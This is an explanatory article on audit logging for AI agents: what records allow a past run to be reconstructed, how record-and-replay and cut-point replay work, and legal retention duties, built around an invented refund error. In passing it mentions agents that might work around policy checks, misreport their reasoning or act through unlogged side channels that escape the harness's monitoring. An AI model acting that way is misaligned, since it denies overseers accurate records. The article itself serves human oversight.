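# Audit logs of AI agents: replaying past decisions, evaluating them afterwards and detecting anomalies

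## What an AI agent's audit log is and what it is used for

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, receives their results and repeats this until the task ends. Agents now delete files, send messages and issue payments, so their mistakes affect more than the text they produce. An audit log is a lasting record of an agent's runs, which the operator keeps so that others can later establish what happened and who authorized it.

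*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability among its principles for autonomous agents, meaning that decisions and actions "must remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) divide the auditor's task into three questions: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They argue that nobody can answer these questions with confidence for most deployed agents. Their evidence is indirect, consisting of a reading of the literature and a security scan of six open-source projects that produced 617 findings. They did not inspect the logs that companies keep.

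### How an agent works

A language model turns text into more text. It cannot open a database or send money, so every agent needs a harness: the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input and carries out the actions it requests. Take an invented online shop whose agent answers customers. A customer writes that the kettle in order 48213 arrived broken and that she would like her 48.20 dollars back. The agent then goes through these steps:

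1. The harness assembles the context, which is the complete text the model receives before a given response. Here it consists of the shop's standing instructions, a description of each function the model may use, the customer's message and a passage from the shop's refund policy. A search component found that passage by ranking stored texts against the customer's message (this is retrieval, and the number behind the ranking is the retrieval score).
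2. The model responds with a tool call, a request that the harness execute a named function. The function is `look_up_order`, and the value that goes with it, the tool argument, is the order number 48213.
3. The harness runs the function, appends the result (a paid total of 48.20 dollars) to the context and queries the model again.
4. The model responds with a second tool call, this time to `issue_refund`. The arguments are order 48213 and amount 48213. The order number has landed in the amount field.
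5. The harness executes the call, and the payment system sends 48,213 dollars to the customer's card.
6. The harness appends the payment system's confirmation and queries the model a third time. The model now requests no tool and writes a message instead: the refund of 48.20 dollars is on its way. That ends the loop.

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the trigger to the final result. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the same cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and points out that an agent's output includes the changes its tool calls make along the way as well as its closing message. In the shop's case, the output that matters is the payment.

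Bolin also explains why the context is hard to work out afterwards. Each request to the model normally repeats everything before it and adds the latest result, so the context grows with every step. Once the context passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. Part of that list is encrypted, so late in a long run the model may be working from text that no user ever saw.

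### Chat transcript, application log, trace and audit log

The customer's chat window shows two messages, and neither suggests a problem. A chat transcript leaves out the instructions, the retrieved passage and both tool calls, which are nearly everything an investigator would want. However, some developers use "transcript" more broadly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses it in its engineering guidance for the complete record of a run, including tool calls. Anthropic distinguishes this record from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

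No one can reliably reconstruct an agent's context from its final message. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a test system that stores the full context before every model call, so researchers can inspect what the agent received instead of inferring it.

A conventional application log, which records events that programmers chose in advance, comes closer because it can include the wrong amount. The shop's payment service might write "refund created, order 48213, amount 48213.00, status ok", marking the mistaken refund as a success. The entry doesn't show what led to the mistake, because the payment service never received the model's context. Many logs hold less than this. Nian and colleagues describe a log that mentions a database call without its arguments or the data it returned. In their terms, the log covers the action, but an auditor cannot recover it.

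*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, describes agent logs as semi-structured. The logging software sets the metadata, such as step type and model name, while the content (questions, retrieved passages, model messages) is mostly free text that differs with every task.

A trace is the set of linked records of all steps in one run. Each step is a span with a start, an end and a parent, so a sub-agent's work appears beneath the step that started it. Engineers use performance traces to find slow, failing or expensive steps. The refund run would look healthy in such a trace because its three model calls and two tool calls were all quick and successful. Whether the trace also holds the texts depends on how the operator set it up.

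In a post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a team that runs agents in production advises sending performance trace data in the background. An outage of the trace store then leaves gaps in the trace, which engineers can accept, but never delays the agent. For audit, the team keeps a separate append-only record (entries can be added but not changed) of every tool call, governance decision and memory operation.

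An auditor needs a more complete log. Nian and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that queries customer records and tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the email, a person approves a reworded version, and the agent sends it. If the log shows only the query and the sent email, the run looks normal, and the auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked around the policy. For the shop, the equivalent gap would be a log that doesn't show whether a member of staff approved the 48,213 dollars or the agent had standing permission to refund any sum. Wang and colleagues found that existing approaches commonly record inputs, outputs and timing, but much less often record the permissions behind an action or the reasoning that led to it.

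An audit log may contain the trace, but it must also preserve the content and the authority behind each step, in a form that resists later editing. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) objects in *NovaFabric* that common tracing products keep their records in databases where someone can alter them. Seyedkazemi Ardebili developed an alternative and relied on the other products' public documentation, but Nian and colleagues make much the same criticism.

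### Five uses of the same record

People often use "replay" for several different things they do with a stored run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines replay as re-running or re-evaluating a decision against the same recorded inputs, which covers two activities. Three of NovaFabric's five "replay modes" execute nothing. It helps to distinguish the following activities.

Reconstruction means establishing from records what the agent received and did. An investigator at the shop would want to know whether the correct total of 48.20 dollars was in the context when the model put 48213 in the amount field, or whether the order database had returned a wrong figure. If the log is good enough, the investigator can find the answer by reading it, without running anything.

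A replay runs the agent's code again, with recorded answers replacing live ones at some or all boundaries. A boundary is a point where a run depends on something that may differ next time, such as a model call, a tool call or a clock. The shop's engineers could use a replay to find out whether the harness, given the same model response, passes 48213 to the payment function again, and whether a new check on refund amounts would have stopped it. If every boundary uses recorded answers, the replay doesn't run the model or move any money.

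A live re-run sends the recorded context to a model again and uses the new response. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls this "a new experiment, not a reproduction". It tests what the model does with this context today and how often it makes the same mistake. The refund function should not be executed during the re-run. If the new response has the right amount, the shop has learned little about the first response, since models vary from one response to the next and providers change them.

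Retrospective evaluation measures quality or safety across the whole stock of old runs, not just the one bad refund, either by grading the runs again or by regenerating responses from their contexts. The shop might count how many of last month's refunds exceeded the order total. A grader (a rule, person or model that assigns a verdict to a recorded response or run) checks the records. Nothing else runs unless the shop also has a model generate new responses, which means doing live re-runs in bulk. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* demonstrates a version of this by collecting traces from an example financial analyst agent, adding human and model feedback, and turning the feedback into tests that developers can rerun.

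Anomaly detection does not depend on someone reporting a problem. Software computes an anomaly signal from logs, during a run or after it, without running the agent again. The signal is a quantity or condition that marks a run as breaking its rules or as unlike its baseline, which is the set of comparable past runs. In the shop's case, such a signal might have flagged the refund before the accountant noticed the loss.

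Which anomalies a review catches depends on the signals it checks. The CNCF post describes an automated review of finished traces that checks duration, cost, number of tool calls, loops and token efficiency (tokens are the units of text by which providers bill). People then examine the sessions it flags. The refund run would pass this review because it was short and cheap, had no loops and produced no error. Comparing the refund amount with earlier refunds would flag it, but would also flag a proper refund on an unusually expensive order, so someone has to check a flagged refund before treating it as an error.

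### Older roots

Replay began as a way to debug programs that did not fail the same way each time. *Execution replay and debugging*, a paper from 2000, explains that consecutive runs of a parallel program on the same input can differ, so a programmer who reruns it to look for a bug may not see the bug again. Execution replay makes the second run follow the first.

The debugger rr, which Mozilla developers built for work on the Firefox browser, is a practical example of this. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) draws a boundary between a program and the operating system. During recording, rr stores what crosses this boundary, mainly the results of requests to the operating system and the timing of interruptions. During replay, the processor executes the program's instructions again, and rr supplies the stored results instead of opening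 the files a second time. The slowdown was less than a factor of two on important application workloads. Replay depends on CPUs being mostly deterministic, so that the same instructions with the same inputs lead to the same state.

Workflow systems, which run long business processes across many machines, use a similar design, but for recovering from crashes. Temporal, for example, keeps a durable event history of each workflow. After a crash, it can rerun the workflow's code from the beginning and use the recorded events to bring it back to where it was. Mistral AI's *Events*, the documentation of its workflow product, describes the same arrangement, in which the system reads the results of completed activities from the history instead of executing them again. A payment that went through before the crash is therefore not sent twice. Temporal requires a workflow's code to make the same decisions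 when given the same history, so the code must not read the clock or draw a random number outside the recorded events.

Anomaly detection has its own history in the operation of ordinary software. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which a parser splits raw log lines into fixed templates and variable values, and later stages look for anomalies, predict failures or search for causes. Before language models, these methods followed rules or learned from examples for one specific task. They worked less well when log formats changed, events were rare or labelled data was scarce.

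### What language models changed

Both replay traditions assume that the code between the recorded inputs behaves the same way every time. An agent's decisions come from a model that isn't guaranteed to do so and often runs on another company's servers. Engineers can get around this by recording the model's response as another outside input. Replay then works again, but because the response is fixed, it reproduces the 48,213-dollar refund without showing the shop why the model wrote that number. Investigating that requires querying the live model again, and each response will be a fresh sample.

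Failures also became harder to notice. Agents loop or produce plausible output that is subtly wrong, but they "don't crash with stack traces", in the words of the CNCF post (a stack trace is the list of active functions that a program prints when it breaks). In the refund run, every line of the application log fits a familiar template, so a detector that considers only the order of templates finds no anomaly. The fault is in the relation between the order total and the refund amount, and the log must contain both values for a check to catch it.

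Language models have also changed how people read logs. Ma and colleagues count 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply them to software logs, most from 2024 and 2025. A model can interpret unfamiliar wording and analyze a log together with support tickets, code and configuration, which older methods did poorly. It can also produce a false explanation that misleads the people handling an incident, so a model's account of the refund needs checking against the log entries.

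## What a log must contain for a past decision to be reconstructed

A log is sufficient for reconstruction if a reader can use it alone to rebuild the exact context before each of the model's responses and the exact effect of each response. For the shop's refund, the reader must be able to recover the text the model had received when it wrote 48213 into the amount field, and confirm that 48,213 dollars then left the shop's account. The reader cannot rely on querying the order database, the search component or the model, because any of them may have changed since.

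A summary such as "agent looked up the order and issued a refund" fails this test, and so does a list of function names with durations. A log can pass the test without showing why the model copied the wrong number.

The operator can store every context whole, or store each part once and record how the harness put the parts together. Storing the parts saves space, since each context repeats most of the previous one, but the log must then identify the version of the harness. With a hash of the original context (a short value computed from the text that changes if any character does), the reader can check that the rebuilt text matches the original.

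### From the test to the fields

Anything in the context can affect the response, including text that no user sees. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* measured this effect in 3,000 runs on six models, keeping the questions and search results fixed while changing a stored memory about the user. When that memory was one sentence naming a publisher the user likes to read, the publisher appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A log with only the question, the search results and the answer would omit the memory that caused the change. The test system used in the paper therefore also records how the harness selected, worded and inserted each memory, along with the request as sent to the provider and any changes to files.

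During long runs, the harness shortens the agent's context, and the user's instructions can be lost. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which programs that condense an agent's context kept on average only 17% of the constraints the user had set. If a shop manager told an agent early in a long session never to refund more than the order total, that rule might be gone by the time the agent handled a refund. Reviewers can notice such a loss only if the log holds the text from before and after each shortening.

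Even the complete request sometimes omits part of the model's input. The servers that run models keep a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text they have already processed. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study of seven families of open-weight models in which a server kept this cached state after the harness had abandoned part of a run. The cached state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the request did not contain the discarded text. They expect the problem mainly in sessions that stay open on the server when the harness discards part of a run. They propose logging the server's cache and session identifiers, or a flag where the provider hides them.

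The log also needs the model's identity and the settings that control how it selects tokens, such as the temperature (how readily it chooses a less likely token) and the random seed, if the request set one. The same model name may not always refer to the same model, so the system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* records both the name requested and the name the provider reports. An outsider still cannot verify that the reported name is accurate.

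If the log holds the full context, it already includes the retrieved passage from the refund policy, so the reader can reconstruct what the model received without knowing how the passage was found. To examine why the search component returned that passage, the reader also needs the query, the identifiers and scores of the passages it ranked, and the version of the index it searched, since the shop may have rewritten its policy since then.

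The log also needs the tool definitions, because their wording can affect which tool a model chooses. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* cites experiments in which a longer or more flattering description made models choose a tool more often. To show the effect of a decision, the log needs the arguments and results of each call. A result of "ok" is a poor record of a payment, so the log should keep the amount, the currency and the payment system's reference number.

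Permissions and approvals might not appear in the context, so the log must record them separately, along with what started the run, who the agent was acting for, and when each step happened. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to write all these records, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

### The refund run as a record

Here is the refund run in a form that passes the test. The labels c1, c2 and c3 stand for the full texts of the three contexts. The shop keeps these texts and their hashes in a separate store, along with the full tool definitions and policy passages.

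```
run          r-7f31, harness 4.2.0
trigger      message m-9920 from customer c-1187, 14 Sep 2026
identity     refund-agent, acting for the support department
permissions  look_up_order: any order
             issue_refund: any amount (rule 12)
approvals    none required, none given
model        requested: shop-model; reported: shop-model-0830
settings     temperature 0.2, no seed
retrieval    query: text of m-9920; index: policy, version 31
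             p-07, score 0.83, placed in context
             p-12, score 0.79, left out
tools        look_up_order, version 2; issue_refund, version 5
10:02:12     model, context c1 -> look_up_order(order=48213)
10:02:14     result: paid_total=48.20 USD
10:02:15     model, context c2 -> issue_refund(order=48213, amount=48213)
10:02:17     result: refund rf-552, 48213.00 USD, ok
10:02:18     model, context c3 -> message: refund of 48.20 on its way
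```

Deleting one field at a time shows what each is for. In the table, deleting a field also deletes any copy of the same information elsewhere in the record.

| Deleted field | Question the investigator can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Context c2 | Did the harness pass the paid total on to the model before the refund? |
| Reported model and settings | Did last week's correct refunds come from the same model? |
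| Query, passages and scores | Did the search miss a more relevant passage by a narrow margin? |
| Index version | Which wording of the refund policy did the search component have? |
| Tool definitions | Did the description of `issue_refund` explain what belongs in the amount field? |
| Arguments | Did the wrong amount come from the model or from the payment system? |
| Results | Did the payment go through, and for how much? |
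| Trigger | Did a customer ask for the refund, or did a scheduled job start the run? |
| Identity | Which department's agent made the payment? |
| Permissions | Was the agent entitled to refund more than the order total? |
| Approvals | Did a member of staff confirm the amount? |
| Times | How old was the order total when the agent issued the refund? |

Full contexts make some of these losses less serious. Context c3, for example, repeats the wrong amount. But retrieval scores, permissions, approvals and the model's reported name normally don't enter a context, so if nobody logs them at the time, they can't be recovered from the contexts later.

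Shah and Kathrotia also measured the effect of removing parts of a log. Their software layer records every movement of content between the agent's context, its history, its memory and the outside world. They simulated 240 runs and planted a fault in 120. Working backwards through the complete records led to the exact faulty step in 98.3% of the faulty runs. That figure fell to 48.3% without the identifiers and labels that link each piece of text to its source, 65.0% without the authorization and cache fields, and 83.3% without the before-and-after comparisons of shortened text. With a log of tool calls alone, it was 16.7%.

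Shah and Kathrotia designed both the record format and the faults, so the 98.3% is weak evidence of how well the format would handle failures nobody anticipated. The sizes of the drops also depend on the mix of faults, since six kinds of fault made up 20 runs each and a field looks more valuable if more kinds require it. The exercise still supports the claim that logging tool calls alone is not enough. The extra records were also small, averaging 524 bytes, because they held mostly hashes and identifiers and left the full text in a separate store.

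Missing approvals and timestamps cause problems in real logs too. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, researchers ran a rule-based monitor over existing agent logs, which rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The monitor caught most attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

### What logging systems record, and where they capture it

The November 2026 review of 90 studies by Wang and colleagues compares logging systems on ten criteria. Three concern where a system observes the agent, five what it records and two how it captures the information. Applied to the refund run, they look like this:

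| Criterion | What would meet it in the refund run |
|---|---|
| Where: execution | One run identifier ties all the steps together |
| Where: invocation | Each model call and tool call has its own entry |
| Where: communication | An entry for the handoff, if a second agent had issued the refund |
| What: execution context | The agent's identity and the state of the run as it changes |
| What: input and result | The argument 48213 and the paid total of 48.20 |
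| What: runtime metadata | Times, token counts, cost |
| What: reasoning | A plan the agent stated, such as "refund the paid total" |
| What: permission information | The rule that allows refunds of any amount |
| How: integrated instrumentation | The harness writes the entry |
| How: boundary interception | A gateway in front of the payment system writes it |

The review's findings on logging rest on only 16 of its 90 studies, the ones about logging itself. The systems in these studies record inputs and outputs more consistently than reasoning and permissions. Wang and colleagues name two that record reasoning and three that record permissions. They say this is because software can observe a call and its result directly, while someone has to deliberately expose the reasoning or attach the permission to the action it allowed.

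If the log omits the agent's reasoning, an analyst can only guess at it later. Watson, one system in the review, generates candidate reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. For the refund, it might generate the explanation that the model confused two numeric fields. That is a plausible hypothesis, but it isn't evidence of what the model did. Recorded reasoning also calls for some caution because models can give inaccurate accounts of themselves, as Shah and Kathrotia explain. A missing permission record is a worse gap in an audit than missing reasoning, since the shop could have logged the permission as a fact.

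The review also finds that logs often lose the connection between agents. If the shop's support agent had passed the refund to a separate payments agent, each might have logged its own work flawlessly, but the investigator would still need something that links the payment to the request.

Most systems capture their data inside the harness, which is the natural place to record anything that never leaves it, such as the retrieval scores, the parts of the context and the permission rule. But the harness logs only what its programmers connected to the log, and it may record a value before other code changes it. For example, if the model asked for 48.20 and a faulty payment module removed the decimal point, the harness log might still show 48.20 instead of 4820.

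Interception records an agent's actions from outside the harness. A gateway between the agent and the payment system records the request it receives, even if the harness recorded something different. AgentSight, another system in the review, attaches probes to the operating system and the encryption interface, so it can observe the traffic with the model and the agent's effects on the machine. This helps with agents that can run arbitrary commands, because they can reach the network without using the harness's logged tools. Shah and Kathrotia list such unlogged side channels among the problems their design leaves open.

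But a gateway's log contains little about the run. It can record that a refund of 48,213 dollars went out at 10:02:17, but not which customer message led to it or what the order total was. Someone has to match the entry to a run afterwards, unless the harness attaches the run's identifier to every outgoing request. Wang and colleagues found only two systems that combine evidence from inside and outside. Keeping both records seems worthwhile for an agent that moves money, because a disagreement between them is a useful finding.

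### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common format for traces and other operating data. Its conventions for generative AI standardize field names so that one tool can read traces from different agents. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to a model, and other documents cover agents, tools and retrieval.

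OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a guide from the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August the repository had no official release and was marked "Development". Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes made before the move: version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for the new name will miss runs logged under the old one, so an archive should record which version of the conventions each run followed.

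In the version from before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require the requested model's name if it is available and the seed if the request includes one. They recommend recording the temperature and the name of the model that responded. The standing instructions and the messages sent to the model, which make up most of the context, are "Opt-In", so an agent can follow the conventions fully and still produce a trace that lacks the data needed to reconstruct any of its contexts.

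The retrieval field has a similar limit. OpenTelemetry's example is a list of document identifiers with scores, such as "doc_123" with 0.95. If someone has edited the document since, the identifier no longer leads to the text the agent retrieved.

OpenTelemetry's standard spans for AI agents record little about authority. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that the agent's identifier, name and version tell a developer which software ran, while an auditor wants to know who authorized it and within what limits. Shah and Kathrotia add that the spans don't record what was dropped when the context was shortened or how often the agent used an approval. In their simulated runs, records modelled on these spans led to the faulty step only 10.8% of the time. Operators can add fields to a span, so OpenTelemetry can still carry an audit record, but its default output shouldn't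 be treated as one.

### Whether the reader can find the evidence

A complete log may still be of little use if the reader can't tell which file is which. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with QuantHarness, a harness for agents that develop trading strategies. The agent turns a written request into code, and the harness checks the code and tries it on past market data (a backtest). A reviewing model then recommends whether to accept the strategy, and the harness freezes the accepted version.

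The test used 44 run records from 30 tasks. In 28 of the records, the researchers had added a harmless comment to the code after its approval, and the harness had either blocked the altered version or let it through because a check was switched off. The auditor, a language model called GPT-5.5, received each record in three forms: files with descriptive names, links and an index by type of evidence; the same files with plain numbers for names; and the final files only. For each record it had to find 12 or 13 items, such as the validation report and the approved code. An item counted as found only if the auditor returned the right location and the matching hash.

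The auditor found 100% of the evidence with the organised files, 43.2% with the same files unorganised and 27.6% with the final files alone. The researchers then used the evidence it had found to replay each run by repeating the validation and the backtest and working out whether the harness had authorized the frozen version. They took the reviewing model's recommendation from the record instead of querying the model again. All 44 replays succeeded from the organised files and none from the other two forms.

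The gap between 43.2% and zero arises because a replay needs all of its inputs. Among the unorganised records, the auditor found everything needed to check the authorization in six and everything needed for the backtest in none. The deletion table suggests that partial evidence can still be enough to answer particular questions.

However, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of organisation. The auditor had only twelve lookups per record but needed 21 or 22 different items for the evidence and the replay, and only the organised files let it fetch several items in one lookup. Mao and colleagues did not test the unorganised files with more lookups, or the organised files with one item per lookup. The 43.2% therefore reflects a tight limit on lookups, and a patient person might recover more from the same files. Real investigators also have limited time, so it is still useful to index the evidence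 by type when the agent runs and to link each approval to the exact version it covered.

### Personal data, deletion and the law

The context needed to reconstruct a decision contains a lot of personal data. The kettle customer's message might include her name, her address and a photograph of her kitchen. The shop has good reasons to remove these details from its logs or to delete the logs after a while, but either step makes a later replay harder.

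Redacting the text after the run makes the stored context differ from what the model received. A live re-run on the redacted text may well produce a different result, because a single sentence about the user mattered so much in the experiment on citations. Redaction does less damage to a replay from recorded answers, provided it doesn't change the values that the harness code uses. Redacting every long number as a possible account number would remove 48213, and therefore the error, from the refund record.

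Shah and Kathrotia suggest logging fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, which are fingerprints computed with a secret key, and keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-restricted store. Order numbers are short, so without the key, anyone could recover one from its hash by trying every possible number. This split protects the customer while the text exists, but a hash can only confirm a text that somebody still has. Once the shop deletes the context, the hash proves only that it existed.

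Another approach is to keep personal data from ever reaching the model. Shah and Kathrotia mention FIDES, a system that replaces sensitive tool outputs with variables. If the shop's model received a variable instead of the customer's address, a log containing that variable would be an exact copy of the context, without redaction. The shop would still have to protect the list that links variables to addresses, and the approach only works when the model doesn't need the real value to decide.

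Deleting logs by age alone can remove records needed to explain the actions of an agent that has a memory. If the agent acts today on a note it kept from a conversation two years ago, that conversation is part of the explanation. Shah and Kathrotia would keep such history for as long as the memory lasts. Agents that operate a screen also produce much larger logs, because nobody can fetch an old screen again and the harness has to archive the images. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand recorded steps then take hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with about half a megabyte for text records that only point to the content.

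The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets minimum logging duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the system.

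These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start dates of the high-risk rules. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

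Article 12 requires less than the sufficiency test does. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification: the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It doesn't mention model contexts, tool arguments or retrieval scores. An agent that refunds kettles is probably not high-risk under the Act, so how long the shop can keep c2 would depend mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation, which allows personal data to be kept only as long as the purpose of the processing requires.

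## Replaying a run from its recorded answers

To replay the refund run, the shop's engineers need software that finds the right recorded answer each time the harness reaches a boundary. The software can count the calls made so far or compare each new request with the recorded ones.

### The basic algorithm

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe the counting method. A developer marks each boundary in the code with a one-line annotation. The boundaries are calls to the model, calls to tools, and routing decisions, which determine what part of the program runs next. Each passage through a boundary is a crossing, and the recorder stores its input and output under the boundary's name and an occurrence number. In outline:

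```
while recording, at each crossing of boundary B:
    add 1 to the counter for B and call the result k
    run the real model or tool on the input
    store the input and output under (B, k)

while replaying, at each crossing of boundary B:
    add 1 to the counter for B and call the result k
    if nothing is stored under (B, k), stop with an error
    return the output stored under (B, k)

at the end of the replay:
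    if any stored output is unused, stop with an error
```

The refund run has five crossings:

```
model[1]          request look_up_order(order=48213)
look_up_order[1]  paid_total=48.20 USD
model[2]          request issue_refund(order=48213, amount=48213)
issue_refund[1]   refund rf-552, 48213.00 USD, ok
model[3]          message: refund of 48.20 on its way
```

Suppose a programmer has since changed the harness so that it looks up every order twice. The second lookup needs `look_up_order[2]`, which doesn't exist, so the replay stops. Without the count check, the replay might continue with answers recorded for other steps.

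The check only counts crossings. It doesn't compare the new input with the recorded one, so `model[2]` returns the same response even if the harness now sends the model a completely different context.

### Matching on the request

Another way to find the right answer is to compute a key from each request and look up the response stored under that key. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a tool that does this. It places a proxy between the agent and the network, records every exchange, and later runs the agent's original command again with outbound traffic blocked. Because it records at the network level, agrepl works with programs in any language, and developers don't have to annotate anything. However, the proxy captures only network traffic, so it doesn't record what a program reads from the clock or a local file.

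The key must include enough of the request to tell different calls apart. An example in the documentation of dream_http_client, a library for web requests, uses only the request's method and address. That would not work for an agent that sends all its model calls to the same address, because every call would have the same key. ActiveGraph, the system presented in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), uses a hash of the whole model request, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions. For a tool call, it uses the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.

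A key this strict won't match if even a trivial detail of the request changes. If the shop's harness writes the current time into the standing instructions, no request will match its recording. Developers usually remove or standardize such values before computing the key, as dream_http_client recommends for timestamps, request identifiers and secrets. They then have to decide which differences are harmless. Removing the date is safe only if the model's decision didn't depend on it, and it might have if refunds have a deadline.

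An agent can also send the same request twice and receive two different responses. Bernstein's *deterministic replay* describes keeping a queue of recorded responses for each key. If the recording holds response A followed by response B, the replay returns A to the first request and B to the second. A third request counts as a failure to reproduce the run. This brings back the occurrence number, but it now counts identical requests instead of everything that crosses one boundary.

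Mudasiru tested agrepl in 250 replays of five workloads and reports a fidelity of 1.0, with the median step taking 98.3% less time. No model ran during these replays, so the score describes only how well agrepl reproduced its recordings. It doesn't measure how often a model would repeat its decision. The time saving is to be expected, since looking up a stored response is much quicker than waiting for a model to write one.

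### Full replay and cut-point replay

In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output. The shop's harness receives the request for 48,213 dollars, passes it to `issue_refund`, receives the recorded "ok" and delivers the message that 48.20 dollars is on its way. The replay repeats the error without paying anyone. The engineers can inspect the arguments that reach `issue_refund` to confirm that the harness passes on the model's number unchanged, then edit the harness and try it on the same response.

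A full replay can't test a change inside the refund function, because that function never runs. If the shop adds a $500 cap to `issue_refund`, the replay still returns the recorded confirmation of a $48,213 refund.

Chawla and Koul's solution is cut-point replay, in which chosen crossings run live with new code while the others return their recorded outputs. They adapted the idea from Temporal, whose tests run changed workflow code against an old event history. For the refund, the two kinds of replay compare as follows:

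| Crossing | Full replay | Cut-point replay with the new cap |
|---|---|---|
| `model[1]` | Recorded request for the order | Recorded request for the order |
| `look_up_order[1]` | Recorded total of 48.20 | Recorded total of 48.20 |
| `model[2]` | Recorded amount of 48213 | Recorded amount of 48213 |
| `issue_refund[1]` | Recorded "ok" | New code runs and refuses the amount |
| `model[3]` | Recorded message | Recorded message or a live model call |

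The engineers now know that the cap would have stopped this refund. However, the recorded message in the last row no longer fits, because the model's context now contains an error instead of the confirmation. The message would tell the customer that her money is on its way just after the cap had blocked it. A count check would miss this mismatch because the message is still the third model response, but a key computed from the whole request would expose it. The engineers can ignore the message if they only care about the payment, or they can call a live model at that point and accept the cost and the possibility that its output will vary between runs.

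The result also depends on where the shop puts the cap. If the cap is in the harness, just before the call to `issue_refund`, a full replay does run it. The cap blocks the call, the recorded refund result goes unused, and the replay ends with a count error. This error means the fix worked, so the engineers have to write the test to expect it.

### Six incidents as regression tests

A regression test runs after each code change to check that an old fault hasn't returned. Chawla and Koul built such tests from six recorded failures, each with a model call, a tool call and a second model call. One is essentially the shop's mistake, a refund whose amount came from the order number. The others are an invoice in the wrong currency, an oversized trade, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. In the oversized trade, a request for about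 $1,000 led the tool to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000.

For each incident, the test replayed the recorded first model response, ran the tool and the second model call live, and checked whether the tool's guard had blocked the action. The tests failed on all six unguarded tools and passed on all six guarded ones and on harmlessly edited versions of them. Tests that replayed the recorded output at every boundary failed on all three versions, because they returned the recorded unsafe result regardless of the tool's code.

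Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the guards and the checks together, so success on these six is weak evidence of how many faults the method would find elsewhere. To try it on faults they hadn't chosen by hand, they generated 192 altered versions of the guarded tools, each with one small change, such as a different comparison sign or constant. A test caught an alteration if the test's verdict changed.

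| Result of the cut-point tests | Altered versions |
|---|---|
| Caught | 51 |
| Missed: no test using these recordings could catch them | 110 |
| Missed: only details that the check ignores changed, such as a status label | 31 |

The tests could not catch the 110 alterations because each incident supplies only one input. Some alterations were in code that the recorded input never reaches, which in the shop's case could be a separate rule for refunds in euros. Others changed the guard without changing its decision on the recorded amount. If someone mistyped the 500-dollar cap as 5,000 dollars, the guard would still block the recorded 48,213 dollars, so the test would pass. Catching that mistake takes another input, such as a refund of 600 dollars. The cut-point tests caught every alteration that let the recorded unsafe action through. A recorded incident therefore protects well against a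 repeat of the same failure, but poorly against similar ones.

Tests that returned recorded outputs at every boundary inevitably caught none of the 192, because they never ran the code that Chawla and Koul had altered. A stronger comparison would be an ordinary test that calls the tool directly with the recorded arguments. In agents this small, it would probably catch about as many as cut-point replay did. Cut-point replay should have more of an advantage in longer runs, where a changed tool's result passes through other code before it causes harm. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that their incidents lack the loops, retries and multiple agents that motivated the work.

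They also repeated the full replays 20 times and found no divergence. However, the agents used simulated models that always respond identically, so the agents would probably have repeated their behavior without any recording. The result shows the replay code works, but it doesn't test replay with a real provider's model.

Recording added little time or storage. It added a median of 23 microseconds per crossing when the records stayed in memory, or 0.008% of a model call assumed to take 300 milliseconds, and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage. With a small real model running on a laptop, calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording on and 3,045 with it off, a difference well within the normal variation between calls. Replaying all six incidents took less than 4 milliseconds, so a team could run the tests on every code change.

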